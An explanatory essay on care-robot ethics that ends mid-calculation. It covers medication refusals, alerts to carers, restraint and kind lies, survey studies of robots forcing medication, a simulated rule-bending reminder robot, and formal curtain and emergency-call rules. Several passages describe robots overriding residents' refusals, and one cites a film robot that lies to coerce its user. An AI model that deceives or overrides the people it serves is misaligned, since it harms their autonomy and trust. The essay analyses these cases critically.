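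A robot's tone can make its attempts at persuasion patronising or manipulative. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a pilot in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met a humanoid Pepper robot. Worries about patronising or infantilising language were common. Respess and colleagues also note the concern that such robots mislead people by displaying human traits. For example, a robot that looks hurt when someone declines medication pressures her by displaying a feeling it doesn't have.

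### Does notifying a carer breach autonomy?

If the robot tells a nurse that a person has refused a tablet, the person loses some privacy but can still decide for herself, since the nurse can accept the refusal. Telling the nurse does affect her autonomy, though, if she takes the tablet because she expects the nurse to argue or her daughter to be upset.

NICE asks for the resident's agreement before staff tell even the prescriber about an ongoing refusal. By that standard, the principle that GenEth learned for medication reminding reports a capable person too readily, because it favours notifying whenever that would prevent slightly more harm. This may matter less in a care home, where staff will read the record anyway, but that reasoning doesn't apply to private homes. If a daughter can open the robot's log on her phone, the robot in effect notifies her of everything it records.

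Agreeing in advance on what the robot will do removes much of the difficulty. NICE's guidance already allows for an agreed plan for when a particular resident refuses. When a robot arrives, a woman could decide that it may tell her nurse, but not her daughter, if she misses her heart drug, and that it may tell nobody if she misses her vitamins. She should be able to change these settings later. If there is no plan, the robot can ask "May I let your doctor know?" instead of warning her that it will notify the doctor, so that she still has a choice.

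A robot is justified in notifying someone without the person's agreement when there is real doubt about her capacity to decide and serious harm could follow soon. This is soft paternalism, because the alert brings someone who can find out whether she understands what she is refusing. If she refuses medication, for example, the robot needs to know how dangerous the missed dose is, how long there is to act, what raised the doubt and who can come, but it doesn't have to establish that she lacks capacity.

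### Physical restraint

Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a carer may restrain somebody who lacks capacity only if the carer reasonably believes that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and only if the restraint is in proportion to how likely and how serious that harm is. A robot would have to judge all of this, as well as how hard it could hold a struggling 85-year-old woman without breaking her wrist, and no robot described so far is close to being able to do so.

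Forcing treatment on a patient may be unwise even when it is lawful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that treatment may fail if the patient won't cooperate, and that force can destroy the trust she will need when she requires care again. Once carers consider these risks, a treatment that seemed clearly beneficial may not be.

A robot can restrain people without holding them. It could stand in a doorway, lock the brakes of a wheelchair or leave a walking frame out of reach. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, gives the example of Sarah, who looks after Amir. Tying him to his chair would be unreasonable restraint, but stopping him from leaving the house alone because of traffic might also deprive him of his liberty. Designers should apply the same caution to a robot that blocks a door. A brief obstruction is easier to defend when, for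 example, it gives a man time to notice that he is about to step onto a dark staircase, though turning on the light would be less restrictive.

### Three refusals

Suppose an alert woman with arthritis declines a painkiller that her doctor has prescribed for use as needed. She knows better than anyone how much pain she is in, and refusing mainly leaves her with discomfort that she can end by changing her mind. The robot should record the refusal, tell her that she can ask for the painkiller later, and leave her alone. If she says that the tablets make her constipated, it can offer to tell the nurse. If the patient instead has advanced dementia and can't describe pain, wincing when she moves is a reason to fetch someone who can assess her.

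A clear-headed man stops taking his blood pressure tablets because he feels well. One missed dose usually matters little, but months without treatment raise his risk of a stroke. A robot that judged the harm of each missed dose separately might class every refusal as trivial and never respond to the pattern.

His reason also suggests a gap in his knowledge, because high blood pressure seldom causes symptoms. The robot should tell him so, once and plainly, and offer to arrange a talk with his doctor, who may be able to change the drug. It needs to know which drug he takes, because some are dangerous to stop suddenly. It must also ask whether he feels faint, in which case he may be right to wait. If he understands all this and still declines, the robot should record his decision, ask whether it may inform the doctor, and stop reminding him. Respecting his decision includes accepting that he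 may have a stroke that the tablets would have prevented.

A woman who has had type 1 diabetes for decades seems confused one evening, pushes the insulin pen away and says that she has never been diabetic. Going without insulin could endanger her life within a day, so recording the refusal and leaving would be negligent. But low blood sugar can cause confusion, and if that is what is wrong with her, persuading her to take more insulin could kill her.

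The robot should call a nurse at once, stay with her, and pass on her latest glucose reading and when she last ate. It doesn't need her agreement to do this, because the danger is urgent and there is good reason to doubt her capacity. If the confusion lasts, PrescQIPP advises staff to assess her capacity for decisions about essential medicines and hold a best-interests meeting if necessary. Staff could use that meeting to decide what the robot should do on other evenings.

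Her wishes still count even if she lacks capacity. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease remain "valuers", people who still care about things even when they can no longer follow the facts of their treatment. If the woman hates having injections in front of other residents, the nurse can take her somewhere private, and she may stop refusing.

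### Can a comforting falsehood be right?

Another woman with dementia won't take her evening tablet until her husband comes home, but he died six years ago. If the robot tells her that he died, she may grieve as though hearing it for the first time, and she may grieve the same way tomorrow. If it tells her that he is on his way, she will probably calm down and may take the tablet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts lying, like threatening force, as a clear case of interference with a person's autonomy. Views derived from Immanuel Kant's often prohibit lying absolutely, even when the motive is kind. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think a lie is justified if it does more good than harm. One of the encyclopedia's examples of paternalism is a doctor who tells a widow that her husband died instantly when he died horribly, a lie that many people would probably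 forgive.

A kind lie is in one respect easier to justify for the woman with dementia than for the widow. The widow could remember the truth and come to terms with it, while the woman with dementia would forget it within the hour and get only the pain. In other respects the lie is harder to justify, because the doctor lies once, but the robot would have to repeat its story every evening while she waits by the door. In a clearer moment she might realise that it had lied, and then distrust what it tells her about her medicines.

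The purpose of the lie also matters. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) discusses the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a care robot looks after a retired jewel thief with dementia. Frank hates hiking and would rather die eating cheeseburgers than live on steamed cauliflower. The robot tells him that if he dies that way, it will have failed and its memory will be wiped, and Frank starts walking. Later it admits that it doesn't care about its memory, saying, "I only said that to coerce you." The lie exploited Frank's sympathy to make him pursue a goal he had rejected. Telling the woman that her husband is coming, so that she will swallow a tablet, is closer to the robot's lie than to what the doctor told the widow.

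A robot can often avoid both lying and stating the painful fact. It could say that she must miss her husband and ask what he was like. This isn't fully candid, because it leaves her false belief in place, but it adds no new falsehood. It also fits Jaworska's view that carers should help people with dementia pursue what they still value, which for this woman includes her husband's company.

That may not be enough if she asks directly, night after night, and the truth devastates her each time. A comforting falsehood may then be the least bad answer, but the robot shouldn't decide that itself. People who know her well should first agree that truthful alternatives have failed, and take account of anything she said about this before she became ill. They should also allow the falsehood only to relieve her distress. If the robot also uses it to get her to take her tablets, the falsehood serves to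 keep her medication on schedule, and they will find it hard to tell whether they are still lying for her sake.

### How people judge a robot that overrides a refusal

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues report a series of experiments on forced medication. Participants read a story set in 2035 in which a patient refuses medicine and a doctor has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse, who is either a human or a robot, has information suggesting that the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse either medicates the patient by force or respects the refusal. Participants rated the decision on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

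People consistently judged a robot more harshly than a human for forcing medication. The table shows how many points lower the robot scored.

| Participants | What else the researchers varied | Robot's shortfall when using force | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135, in a library | Nothing | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 981, online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not | 0.02 |
| 267, in a library | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if not | 0.03 |
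| 500, online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 1.44 | 0.06 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in scores that an effect explains once the other effects are set aside. Here it measures how much the gap between human and robot depended on the use of force. Values of 0.02 to 0.06 are small to moderate. When the nurse respected the refusal, there was no consistent gap. The use of force often affected scores more than who used it did, and its partial η² was 0.17 in the last experiment.

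The researchers also read the forced-medication story to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Most reacted with aversion or fear, and many were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. They disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought force from a human would be more disturbing, because a human would know what she was doing. Others preferred a nurse who could at least explain herself.

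A team in Portugal later adapted the story to a milder kind of paternalism. It recruited 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, who each read one of eight versions. In each version, a patient with no cognitive problems refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. A human or robot nurse explains either the benefits of taking it or the harms of not taking it, then either respects the decision or tells the patient that she will have to take the medicine. The scores below also run from 1 to 7.

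| Judgement of the nurse | Respects the refusal | Insists | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 |

Respecting the refusal made the nurse seem much warmer but slightly less competent and trustworthy. The difference in trust appeared only when the nurse had talked about the benefits of the medicine. Participants held the human nurse more responsible than the robot (4.44 against 3.30, partial η² 0.116). But they found the robot's decisions as acceptable as the human's, even when the robot insisted.

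So people may hold robots to a stricter standard only when the action is drastic. A newer study led by Laakasuo fits this idea. Participants in Finland, Czechia and Great Britain read about patients in a coma and were less willing to accept euthanasia decisions from AI than from doctors, according to AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans*. But the Finnish and Portuguese experiments also differed in their wording and participants, which could explain their different results.

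### Why approval does not settle what is right

People's approval depended partly on things that have no bearing on whether the nurse acted rightly. In the third experiment by Laakasuo and colleagues, approval fell if the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, although the story didn't link the death to the nurse's decision. This effect (partial η² 0.07) was larger than the extra disapproval of force by a robot. In the second experiment, participants preferred an incompetent human nurse to use force, by 0.35 points, and a competent one to respect the refusal, although a nurse's competence doesn't change the patient's right to refuse.

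The Portuguese results also support conflicting designs. Accepting refusals would make a robot seem warmer, but insisting would make it seem more competent, and the scores can't show which impression it ought to give. The scores don't come from the people most affected, either. The participants were 39 years old on average, and only 11.5% had ever needed healthcare assistance themselves.

The main objection comes from the debate about capacity, and better sampling wouldn't remove it. The bioethicists Charles Culver and Bernard Gert proposed that doctors could call some harmful refusals irrational by asking how most reasonable people would judge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a patient who has been on dialysis for years, can't have a transplant, and chooses to die because she finds her life unbearable. Most dialysis patients choose otherwise, and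 people disagree deeply about how much suffering is too much. If the majority's view decided the matter, she would lose her right to refuse treatment just when she needs it.

People's opinions about such robots can still be useful when they give reasons. Several of the Finnish residents feared a robot because nobody could negotiate with it or ask it to explain the order. One 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could at least go back to the doctor and find out what the order meant. A designer can address this concern, however many people share it, by making sure that anyone who refuses a robot's help can quickly reach a person who knows why the robot is offering it.

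## Can one robot be adjusted to different care homes?

Care homes differ over how soon to call a nurse and how much risk a resident may take, so a robot that suits one home may be wrong for the next. Ramanayake and Nallur, computer scientists at University College Dublin, argue that ethical requirements vary too much between places for any robot to be universal. They propose a robot with adjustable settings instead. It has a few fixed rules, and it overrides one only if stored expert judgements support doing so and the override fits the character the home has chosen for the robot. They call this pro-social rule bending.

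The idea comes from research on people at work. The management scholar Elizabeth Morrison used the term "pro-social rule breaking" for deliberately breaking a rule to benefit someone else, and found that 60% of the rule-breaking in one of her studies had such motives. Emergency medical staff, for example, tend to depart from protocol when it doesn't match what the patient needs.

Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models?*, studied when people think this is worth doing. They asked 156 people to imagine volunteering at a COVID vaccination centre, where they could keep to the official schedule or divert some doses to local celebrities, who would persuade sceptics to get vaccinated. In the low-risk version, the people who had to wait two more weeks were aged 50 to 75, and participants were willing to postpone up to 50% of them on average. This fell to 35% when those waiting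 were over 75 and to 22% when they were frontline health workers. These figures overstate people's willingness a little, because the survey didn't accept zero. In every version, participants also wanted the celebrities to convince at least a third of the community on average.

Ramanayake and colleagues conclude that a machine should bend a rule only for a large gain, and never if doing so would significantly harm anyone. This limit is sensible, but a survey about vaccines can't establish it for care robots.

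### The bathroom dilemma

Ramanayake and Nallur first tested the idea in a simulation, described in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023). A robot follows a resident who lives alone. It records her daily activities so that others can spot cognitive problems. She tells it not to follow her into the bathroom, and then stays there longer than usual. The robot can wait outside, go in, or leave to charge its battery.

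One of the robot's rules forbids it to enter until she lifts the ban. The designers set the weight it gives to wellbeing at 9 out of 10, and the weights for autonomy and for keeping its battery charged at 3 each. They compared it with a robot that only follows rules and a utilitarian robot that adds up benefits and harms.

When the resident never came out, the rule-following robot stayed outside and the utilitarian robot went in only after a long wait. The rule-bending robot went to check after about 15 minutes, which could save her life. In another run, she was fine but took 20 minutes, so the rule-bending robot walked in on her unnecessarily.

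At minute 15, these two situations look the same from the corridor, so a robot that goes in early enough to help in one will intrude in the other. Visits in the simulation averaged 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5. If their lengths follow a bell curve, about one visit in six lasts more than 15 minutes. A resident who uses the bathroom six times a day could then expect a robot that enters at minute 15 to walk in about once a day. The simulated robot could not call through the door first, which would be the obvious remedy.

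### How the reminder robot works

*Virtue Ethics for Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) applies the method to the medication refusal case, again in simulation. The resident can answer a reminder with "snooze," which makes the robot wait three time steps, or "acknowledge," which makes it watch for two steps to see whether she takes the medicine. If she doesn't, the robot can remind her again, record the missed dose, or alert a care worker.

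The robot has two fixed rules:

1. It may not disobey the resident's instructions.
2. If she acknowledges a reminder and doesn't take the medicine, it must report this to the care worker.

The second rule makes escalation the default, so in this dilemma bending the rules usually means leaving the resident alone.

The robot then scores each option for autonomy:

| What the robot does | Autonomy score |
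|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction | 1 |
| Only records the missed dose | 0.5 |
| Acts when there is no instruction | 0 |
| Follows up for the *f*th time | −0.1 × *f* |
| Disobeys an instruction, or reports to a care worker | −0.7 |
| Physically restrains the resident | −1 |

Nobody knows exactly what a missed dose will do, so the robot estimates the wellbeing score using a Gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The curve's shape depends on the medicine's impact, *m*, and the number of doses in a row that the resident has already missed, *d*. The impact is 1 for a painkiller, 2 for a blood pressure tablet and 3 for insulin.

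```
shape = 1.325m² − 9.475m + 18.15
scale = e^(−2.65 − d/2) + 0.01
most likely wellbeing = (shape − 1) × scale − 1
```

For a painkiller with no earlier missed doses, the shape is 10 and the scale is about 0.081, so the most likely wellbeing is 9 × 0.081 − 1, or about −0.27. The robot counts each follow-up it makes as a fraction of a missed dose. The values below are for the other combinations, before any follow-ups.

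| Medicine | No earlier doses missed | Two earlier doses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | −0.27 | −0.68 |
| Blood pressure tablet | −0.72 | −0.87 |
| Insulin | −0.95 | −0.98 |

Next, the robot finds the three stored cases most similar to the present one. Each case records a situation, an action, an expert's verdict on the action, and the value behind that verdict, either autonomy or wellbeing. The robot then combines the three verdicts. In the bathroom version, more similar cases had more weight, up to a fixed maximum.

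Unlike Hal's program, this technique, called case-based reasoning, never turns the cases into a general rule. A designer therefore has no rule to read in advance, but can trace any decision to the cases behind it and correct them. The robot also keeps some record of the teacher's reason, even if only one word, whereas Hal never received a reason.

Finally, three settings define the robot's character: its concern for autonomy, its concern for wellbeing, and its propensity to take risks. They come into play only when the rules and the stored cases disagree. Suppose a rule forbids an action that the experts accept for the sake of autonomy. The robot may override the rule if the action passes three tests, where each setting can be as high as 10:

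```
autonomy score  ≥ (10 − autonomy setting) / 10
wellbeing score ≥ (wellbeing setting − 10) / 10
greatest expected risk ≤ (e^(risk setting / 4.17) − 1) / 10
```

So the gain has to be large enough, the loss on the other value small enough, and the risk low enough. This follows the pattern in the vaccine study, except that whoever chooses the settings decides what counts as enough. The limit on risk rises slowly at first and then steeply, from 0.03 at a setting of 1 to 0.23 at 5 and 0.77 at 9.

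The robot can also reject an action that the rules allow, if the experts disapprove of it and it either does too much damage to the value they had in mind or carries too much risk.

### Why call it virtue ethics?

Virtue ethics judges conduct by the character it expresses, and holds that people learn to act well by watching those who already do. It doesn't expect anyone to write a complete code of good conduct. Ramanayake and Nallur draw on this by using stored cases to stand in for the good example of experienced carers, and settings to stand in for character. Nallur writes in *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, a set of slides on the project, that earlier virtue-ethical machines relied on learning alone, which made them flexible but hard to predict. A stable character should make a robot easier to predict, since people who know a cautious nurse can usually guess what she will do.

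Comparing the robot's settings to virtues is useful, but the comparison only partly fits. A virtue is by definition good to have, and a kind person doesn't choose how much to care about a patient's health. A robot's wellbeing setting can be 1 or 9, and nothing in the method makes either value a better character. The settings are closer to temperament than to virtue, and any goodness the robot has must come mainly from its cases and rules.

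### One decision from start to finish

A resident has missed two painkillers and the third is due. She snoozes the reminder, then acknowledges the next one but doesn't take the tablet. The robot follows up, and she does the same again. Suppose the robot's settings are 9 for autonomy, 1 for wellbeing and 9 for risk, illustrative numbers for a character that puts autonomy first and tolerates risk.

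1. The robot considers reminding her again, recording the missed dose, or alerting the care worker.
2. The second rule requires a report, so recording alone would break it.
3. Recording scores 0.5 for autonomy, and alerting scores −0.7. The most likely wellbeing is a little below −0.68 because of the follow-up.
4. In the closest stored cases, the expert approved of recording, out of respect for autonomy, and disapproved of alerting.
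5. Recording needs at least 0.1 for autonomy and at least −0.9 for wellbeing, and it has both. With a limit of 0.77, the risk is acceptable too.
6. Alerting falls below the lowest autonomy score that this character accepts for an action the expert rejects, which is −0.1.
7. Only recording is left, so the robot records the missed dose and stops.

Changing one setting can change the outcome. With a wellbeing setting of 5, recording would need a wellbeing score of at least −0.5 and would fail. With a risk setting of 1, recording would have to carry almost no risk, and it would also fail. In both cases, alerting would still be unacceptable because of its effect on autonomy, so the robot would reject every action that could end the episode and remind her again.

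### What the four characters did

Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters and ran six cases, combining the three medicines with either no earlier missed doses or two. In every run, the resident snoozed a reminder, acknowledged the next one without taking the medicine, and kept repeating this pattern.

All four characters alerted the care worker after the first round when the medicine was insulin, and also when it was a blood pressure tablet and two had already been missed. For a first missed blood pressure tablet, the character that favoured wellbeing again raised the alert after one round, and the other three after three rounds.

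The characters differed most over the painkiller:

| Character | No earlier doses missed | Two earlier doses missed |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy, very low risk | Keeps reminding until the simulation ends | Keeps reminding until the simulation ends |
| High autonomy, high risk | Records after three rounds | Records after two rounds |
| Moderate on all three settings | Records after three rounds | Keeps reminding until the simulation ends |
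| High wellbeing, high risk | Alerts after two rounds | Alerts after one round |

The expert favoured recording in both cases.

The agreement about insulin is reassuring, but it is little evidence of how the characters work, because the rules and the expert both called for an alert and the robot never used its settings. The settings would matter if somebody added a case in which merely recording a missed insulin dose was acceptable. Even then, the lowest wellbeing setting, 1, requires a score of at least −0.9, and insulin's most likely score is −0.95, so the formula seems to provide a second safeguard with a narrow margin.

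The painkiller results are stranger, because a manager who wanted a robot that respects autonomy and avoids risk would probably not expect one that asks the same question all evening. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that this behaviour isn't ideal, but they call it predictable because it fits the robot's character. The repetition looks more like a gap in the design. At the end of each round, the robot's ethical software recommended reminding, recording and alerting equally, so the robot fell back on its ordinary behaviour. It also never recorded the missed dose, so the next carer would have had no note of it.

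Moderate settings don't guarantee moderate behaviour either. When two earlier doses had been missed, one extreme character made a note and another called for help, while the moderate one only kept giving reminders. This is partly because the wellbeing formula assumes that harm builds up with every missed dose, even though someone who skips three painkillers may simply not be in pain. It scores a third missed painkiller almost as badly as a first missed blood pressure tablet.

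She also can't tell the robot so, because "snooze" and "acknowledge" are her only answers. When the robot scores recording at 0.5, it treats a missed dose as intentional, but she can't state her intention and the robot can't ask about it. A "no, thank you" button would probably do more for her autonomy than any of the settings.

### What the ethicists' ratings measure

Two ethicists rated each of the four robots in each of the six cases, from 1 for completely unacceptable to 5 for highly acceptable. The 48 ratings average 4.1, and the only one below 3 is a 2 for the moderate robot that kept reminding the resident about her painkiller.

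These are good marks, but Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take into account the robot's character, its rules and the expert opinion stored for the case. A high rating can therefore mean that the robot did what its design implied, whether or not the design was right. In the blood pressure case with two earlier missed doses, all four robots did the same thing, so a resident would have experienced the same alert from each. The second ethicist still gave them 3, 3, 4 and 5. The two 3s went to the robots that favoured autonomy, because this ethicist expected them to act on their character even against the expert's opinion.

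The average also combines two kinds of case. Ratings average 4.5 in the three cases where every robot alerted the care worker at once, and 3.7 in the three where the settings made a difference. The adjustable part of the design, which the study was meant to demonstrate, received lower ratings, though still respectable ones.

Nallur's slides describe a later Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person controls the robot, with care workers and older adults, who are better placed to judge what living with such a robot would be like. On average, trust rose significantly more for robots that bent rules than for the comparison robots. Participants were also highly satisfied with the explanations, though these affected trust less. The result suggests that people aren't put off by a robot that departs from its instructions for their benefit, but Nallur gives no figures, and people's trust in a robot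 doesn't show that its decisions are right.

### One practitioner's judgement

The reminder robot learned when to tell a nurse about a tablet from the verdicts of one elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience in care facilities, although Ramanayake and Nallur sometimes write of "experts". Someone from another home, or a resident, might have judged the same cases differently.

The choice of teacher matters even more because the stored cases limit what the settings can do. A home that sets autonomy to 10 will still get a robot that reports a missed blood pressure tablet if the practitioner thought it should. Ramanayake and Nallur regard this limit as a safety measure against extreme characters, and it does work as one. But it also means that a home which adjusts only the settings gets a robot that still relies on someone else's opinions, only partly adapted to that home.

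The practitioner's opinions covered all six simulated cases, so the simulation didn't test how the robot handles an unfamiliar one. Nallur reports that in later tests with unfamiliar cases, the robots did better as the number and variety of stored cases grew, but had limited ability to apply cases from one dilemma to another. Cases about bathrooms may not help much with decisions about medicines, so a home that gives its robot a new job would probably need new cases for that job.

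### The moral choice inside a score

The scores also contain judgements, which homes are less likely to notice because the scores aren't among the settings. The clearest example is that reporting to a care worker scores −0.7, the same as disobeying the resident outright, even though a nurse who reads the report can still accept the resident's refusal.

The score that the designers give to reporting strongly affects what the robot does. When the expert disapproves of an alert on autonomy grounds, a score of −0.7 lets the robot rule it out at any autonomy setting above 3. With a score of −0.2, the robot would rule it out on those grounds only at settings above 8, so most robots would call somebody about the painkiller instead of making a note or asking again. Neither score is obviously correct. A resident who has asked her nurse to monitor her medicines might score a report at 0, and one who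 dreads her daughter's phone calls might score it close to −1.

Follow-ups raise a similar problem. Each one lowers the autonomy score by 0.1 for every follow-up so far, so the seventh lowers it as much as a report to the care worker does. Some residents would rather have the care worker told than get a seventh reminder, while others would be happy to keep snoozing reminders all evening. A designer could let residents adjust these scores, which might suit them better than a general "autonomy" setting.

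### Policies that no setting can reach

Ramanayake and Nallur point out a limitation of their own system. Suppose a home wants its robot to alert staff immediately about a first missed painkiller, but only to record a first missed blood pressure tablet after a few reminders. No combination of settings will produce this. To alert staff immediately about the painkiller, the robot must be set to give wellbeing a high priority. With that setting, it will also alert them about the blood pressure tablet, because the formula rates missing that tablet as worse.

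The policy could make sense in a hospice, even though it sounds backwards. A resident in her last weeks may gain nothing from lower blood pressure, while untreated pain spoils her day. No combination of settings can produce this policy, because each setting applies to all medicines.

To get round the problem, the hospice could change the impact ratings so that painkillers count as vital and blood pressure tablets as minor. It could also change the stored cases, which Ramanayake and Nallur recommend when the settings aren't enough. If an immediate alert about painkillers were approved in those cases, they would be consistent with the second rule, and the robot would raise the alert whatever its character. New cases could also support recording the missed blood pressure tablet, if the robot's character allowed it.

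However, editing cases gives a manager much more power than adjusting settings such as autonomy, because the manager can then rewrite the practitioner's verdicts instead of being bound by them. Such changes are easy to trace because the robot logs which cases influenced each decision. A home would also need to record who changed a case and why, and let residents and inspectors see the changes.

### Should a home be free to choose a risk-tolerant robot?

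Homes have good reason to want some control. *Making Robots Usable* (2025) argues that robots are still rare in elder care partly because the people who work with them can't configure them. In that study, care workers used a smartphone app to adapt a Pepper robot to their residents' needs. Staff who can do this could probably also adjust three ethical settings if someone explained what each one does.

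Ramanayake and Nallur expect the facility to make the choice. One home might pick a robot that promotes autonomy and accepts risk, and another might pick one that promotes autonomy only when the risk is minimal. But the resident bears almost all of that risk. A nurse who bends a rule has reason to be careful because she could lose her job, whereas the robot faces no such penalty and the home may even gain. In the simulation, the risk-tolerant robot that favoured autonomy never called anyone about a painkiller, so a home short of staff could choose it to reduce interruptions and describe the choice as respect for residents. A home worried about complaints has an incentive to choose a robot that reports everything.

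A resident who has decision-making capacity should choose the risk setting for her own medicines. A shared robot could load each resident's profile when it enters her room. The home would still have a say over risks to other people, how staff spend their time, and alerts when a resident's capacity is in doubt.

For each resident who can't make the choice, staff and relatives would have to make it in that resident's best interests. A single setting for a whole dementia ward would be easier to manage, but it would apply the same tolerance for risk to a man who needs a daily seizure tablet as to a neighbour who takes only vitamins.

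## How can vague rules be made precise and enforced?

A care home may want its robot to respect residents' dignity and avoid upsetting them, but no sensor measures dignity, and somebody has to decide how much distress is too much. In one approach, people write the rules in a strict format that a computer can check for mistakes before the robot starts work and enforce while it is working. This approach is mostly top-down, because the rules come from discussion among experts and users rather than from labelled cases.

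### From "dignity" to a rule about curtains

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, propose what they call SLEEC rules, which draw on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. They derive the rules in five stages:

1. List the general principles that apply, such as dignity and privacy.
2. Match each principle to something the robot can do, and write a simple first rule.
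3. Look for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns that the simple rule raises.
4. Find concerns that conflict, and resolve the conflicts where possible.
5. Label the rules, assess their effects, and add exceptions.

In adult care, respecting a resident's dignity includes using her preferred title, keeping her medical details confidential, letting her make her own tea, and helping her put on religious vestments. Townsend and colleagues stress that every step from a principle to specific actions takes judgement, and that people may revise the principle once they see what it implies.

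A recurring example is a rule for a robot that opens curtains. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, discuss a version with two exceptions, which amounts to this:

```
If the user asks for open curtains, open them
    unless she is undressed: keep them closed and explain why
    unless she is highly distressed: open them
```

The exception for when the woman is undressed is paternalistic, because it overrides her request to protect her privacy. A human carer would probably hand her a dressing gown and then open the curtains. The rule allows the robot only two actions, so it can't do this.

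### When exceptions collide

The exceptions conflict if the woman is both undressed and highly distressed, because the first requires the robot to keep the curtains closed and the second requires it to open them. Designers resolve this by giving later exceptions priority over earlier ones, so the order of the exceptions also ranks values, in this case relief from distress above privacy.

Suppose a designer swaps the two exceptions, so that privacy takes priority. The exception for distress is then redundant, because it never applies when the resident is undressed, and otherwise the robot would open the curtains under the basic rule anyway. A designer who had added the exception to help distressed residents might not notice this.

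The swapped rule also shows that "unless" is ambiguous. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a language in which the robot follows the last exception whose condition is true. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter reading, in which an exception applies only if every exception before it is also true. If the woman is undressed but calm, the robot keeps the curtains closed under the first reading. Under the second, it opens them, because the exception for distress is false and the robot never reaches the one for undress. When the exceptions are in their original order, both readings always lead to the same action.

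Assadi and Inverardi avoid the word by rewriting the rule as a series of conditions: if she is dressed, open the curtains; if she isn't dressed and isn't highly distressed, keep them closed; otherwise, open them. This version is unambiguous, but it omits the instruction to explain the refusal, so the robot would refuse her request without saying anything. Somebody should therefore compare each translation with the original.

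Separate rules can conflict too. Calinescu and colleagues take their examples from ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. It has these two rules, among others:

- If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes.
- If somebody is lying on the floor, it must call within four minutes. If she doesn't agree to the call, it must not call during that time.

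Suppose a woman falls and tells the robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The rules then require the robot to call by minute three but forbid it to call before minute four. A model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a system allows, can find such conflicts automatically.

Calinescu and colleagues resolve this conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute, so that it always ends before the deadline for a fire. But this weakens the woman's refusal when there is no fire, because after one minute no rule prevents the robot from calling an ambulance she has declined. An exception for fire would have resolved the conflict without weakening her refusal. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when the robot is running, so the shorter ban may have been unnecessary.

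A different tool checks the whole set of rules against two lists that people write, one of things that must never happen and one of things the robot must remain able to do. It found that ALMI could never call for help for an unconscious person, because she can't agree to the call and the rule treated the lack of a "yes" as a "no". (Hal's insulin rule also depended on what a missing record meant, but there the default was cautious.) Calinescu and colleagues changed the rule so that the ban applies only if the person is responsive. The robot now needs a way to tell, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

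The corrected rule still doesn't cover a woman who has hit her head and mumbles that she is fine. Because she is responsive and hasn't agreed to a call, the robot must wait a minute before calling, and no rule requires it to call after that. The designers would need to add a condition for when her decision-making capacity is in doubt, and a way for the robot to detect this.

### How distressed is "highly distressed"?

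The curtain rule also depends on two vague terms, "undressed" and "highly distressed". Assadi and Inverardi make them precise with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. A fuzzy rule is an if-then rule whose conditions can be partly true.

For clothing, the user gives each garment a score. In the paper's example, a dress scores 1, a nightgown 0.8, trousers 0.5 and a T-shirt 0.4, and the user counts as dressed when the total is at least 0.8. A T-shirt with trousers is therefore enough, but a T-shirt alone isn't. This is a sensible use of the method, because people differ about what they are willing to be seen in.

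Distress is harder to measure, so the robot estimates it from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It sorts each into three overlapping categories, so a heart rate can be, for example, 0.7 "medium" and 0.3 "high". Each fuzzy rule then assigns one combination of categories a distress level of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high).

Assadi and Inverardi leave out the arithmetic of their example, but an invented case can illustrate it. Suppose a woman is fully "old" and her temperature is fully "medium". Her blood pressure is 0.4 medium and 0.6 high, and her heart rate is 0.7 medium and 0.3 high. Four rules apply, and each is only as strong as its weakest condition because all of its conditions have to hold.

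| Blood pressure | Heart rate | Strength of the rule | Level of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (0.4) | Medium (0.7) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Medium (0.4) | High (0.3) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| High (0.6) | Medium (0.7) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| High (0.6) | High (0.3) | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The robot takes an average of the levels, in which stronger rules count for more:

```
(0.4×0.5 + 0.3×0.5 + 0.6×0.8 + 0.3×0.8) / (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3)
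    = 1.07 / 1.6
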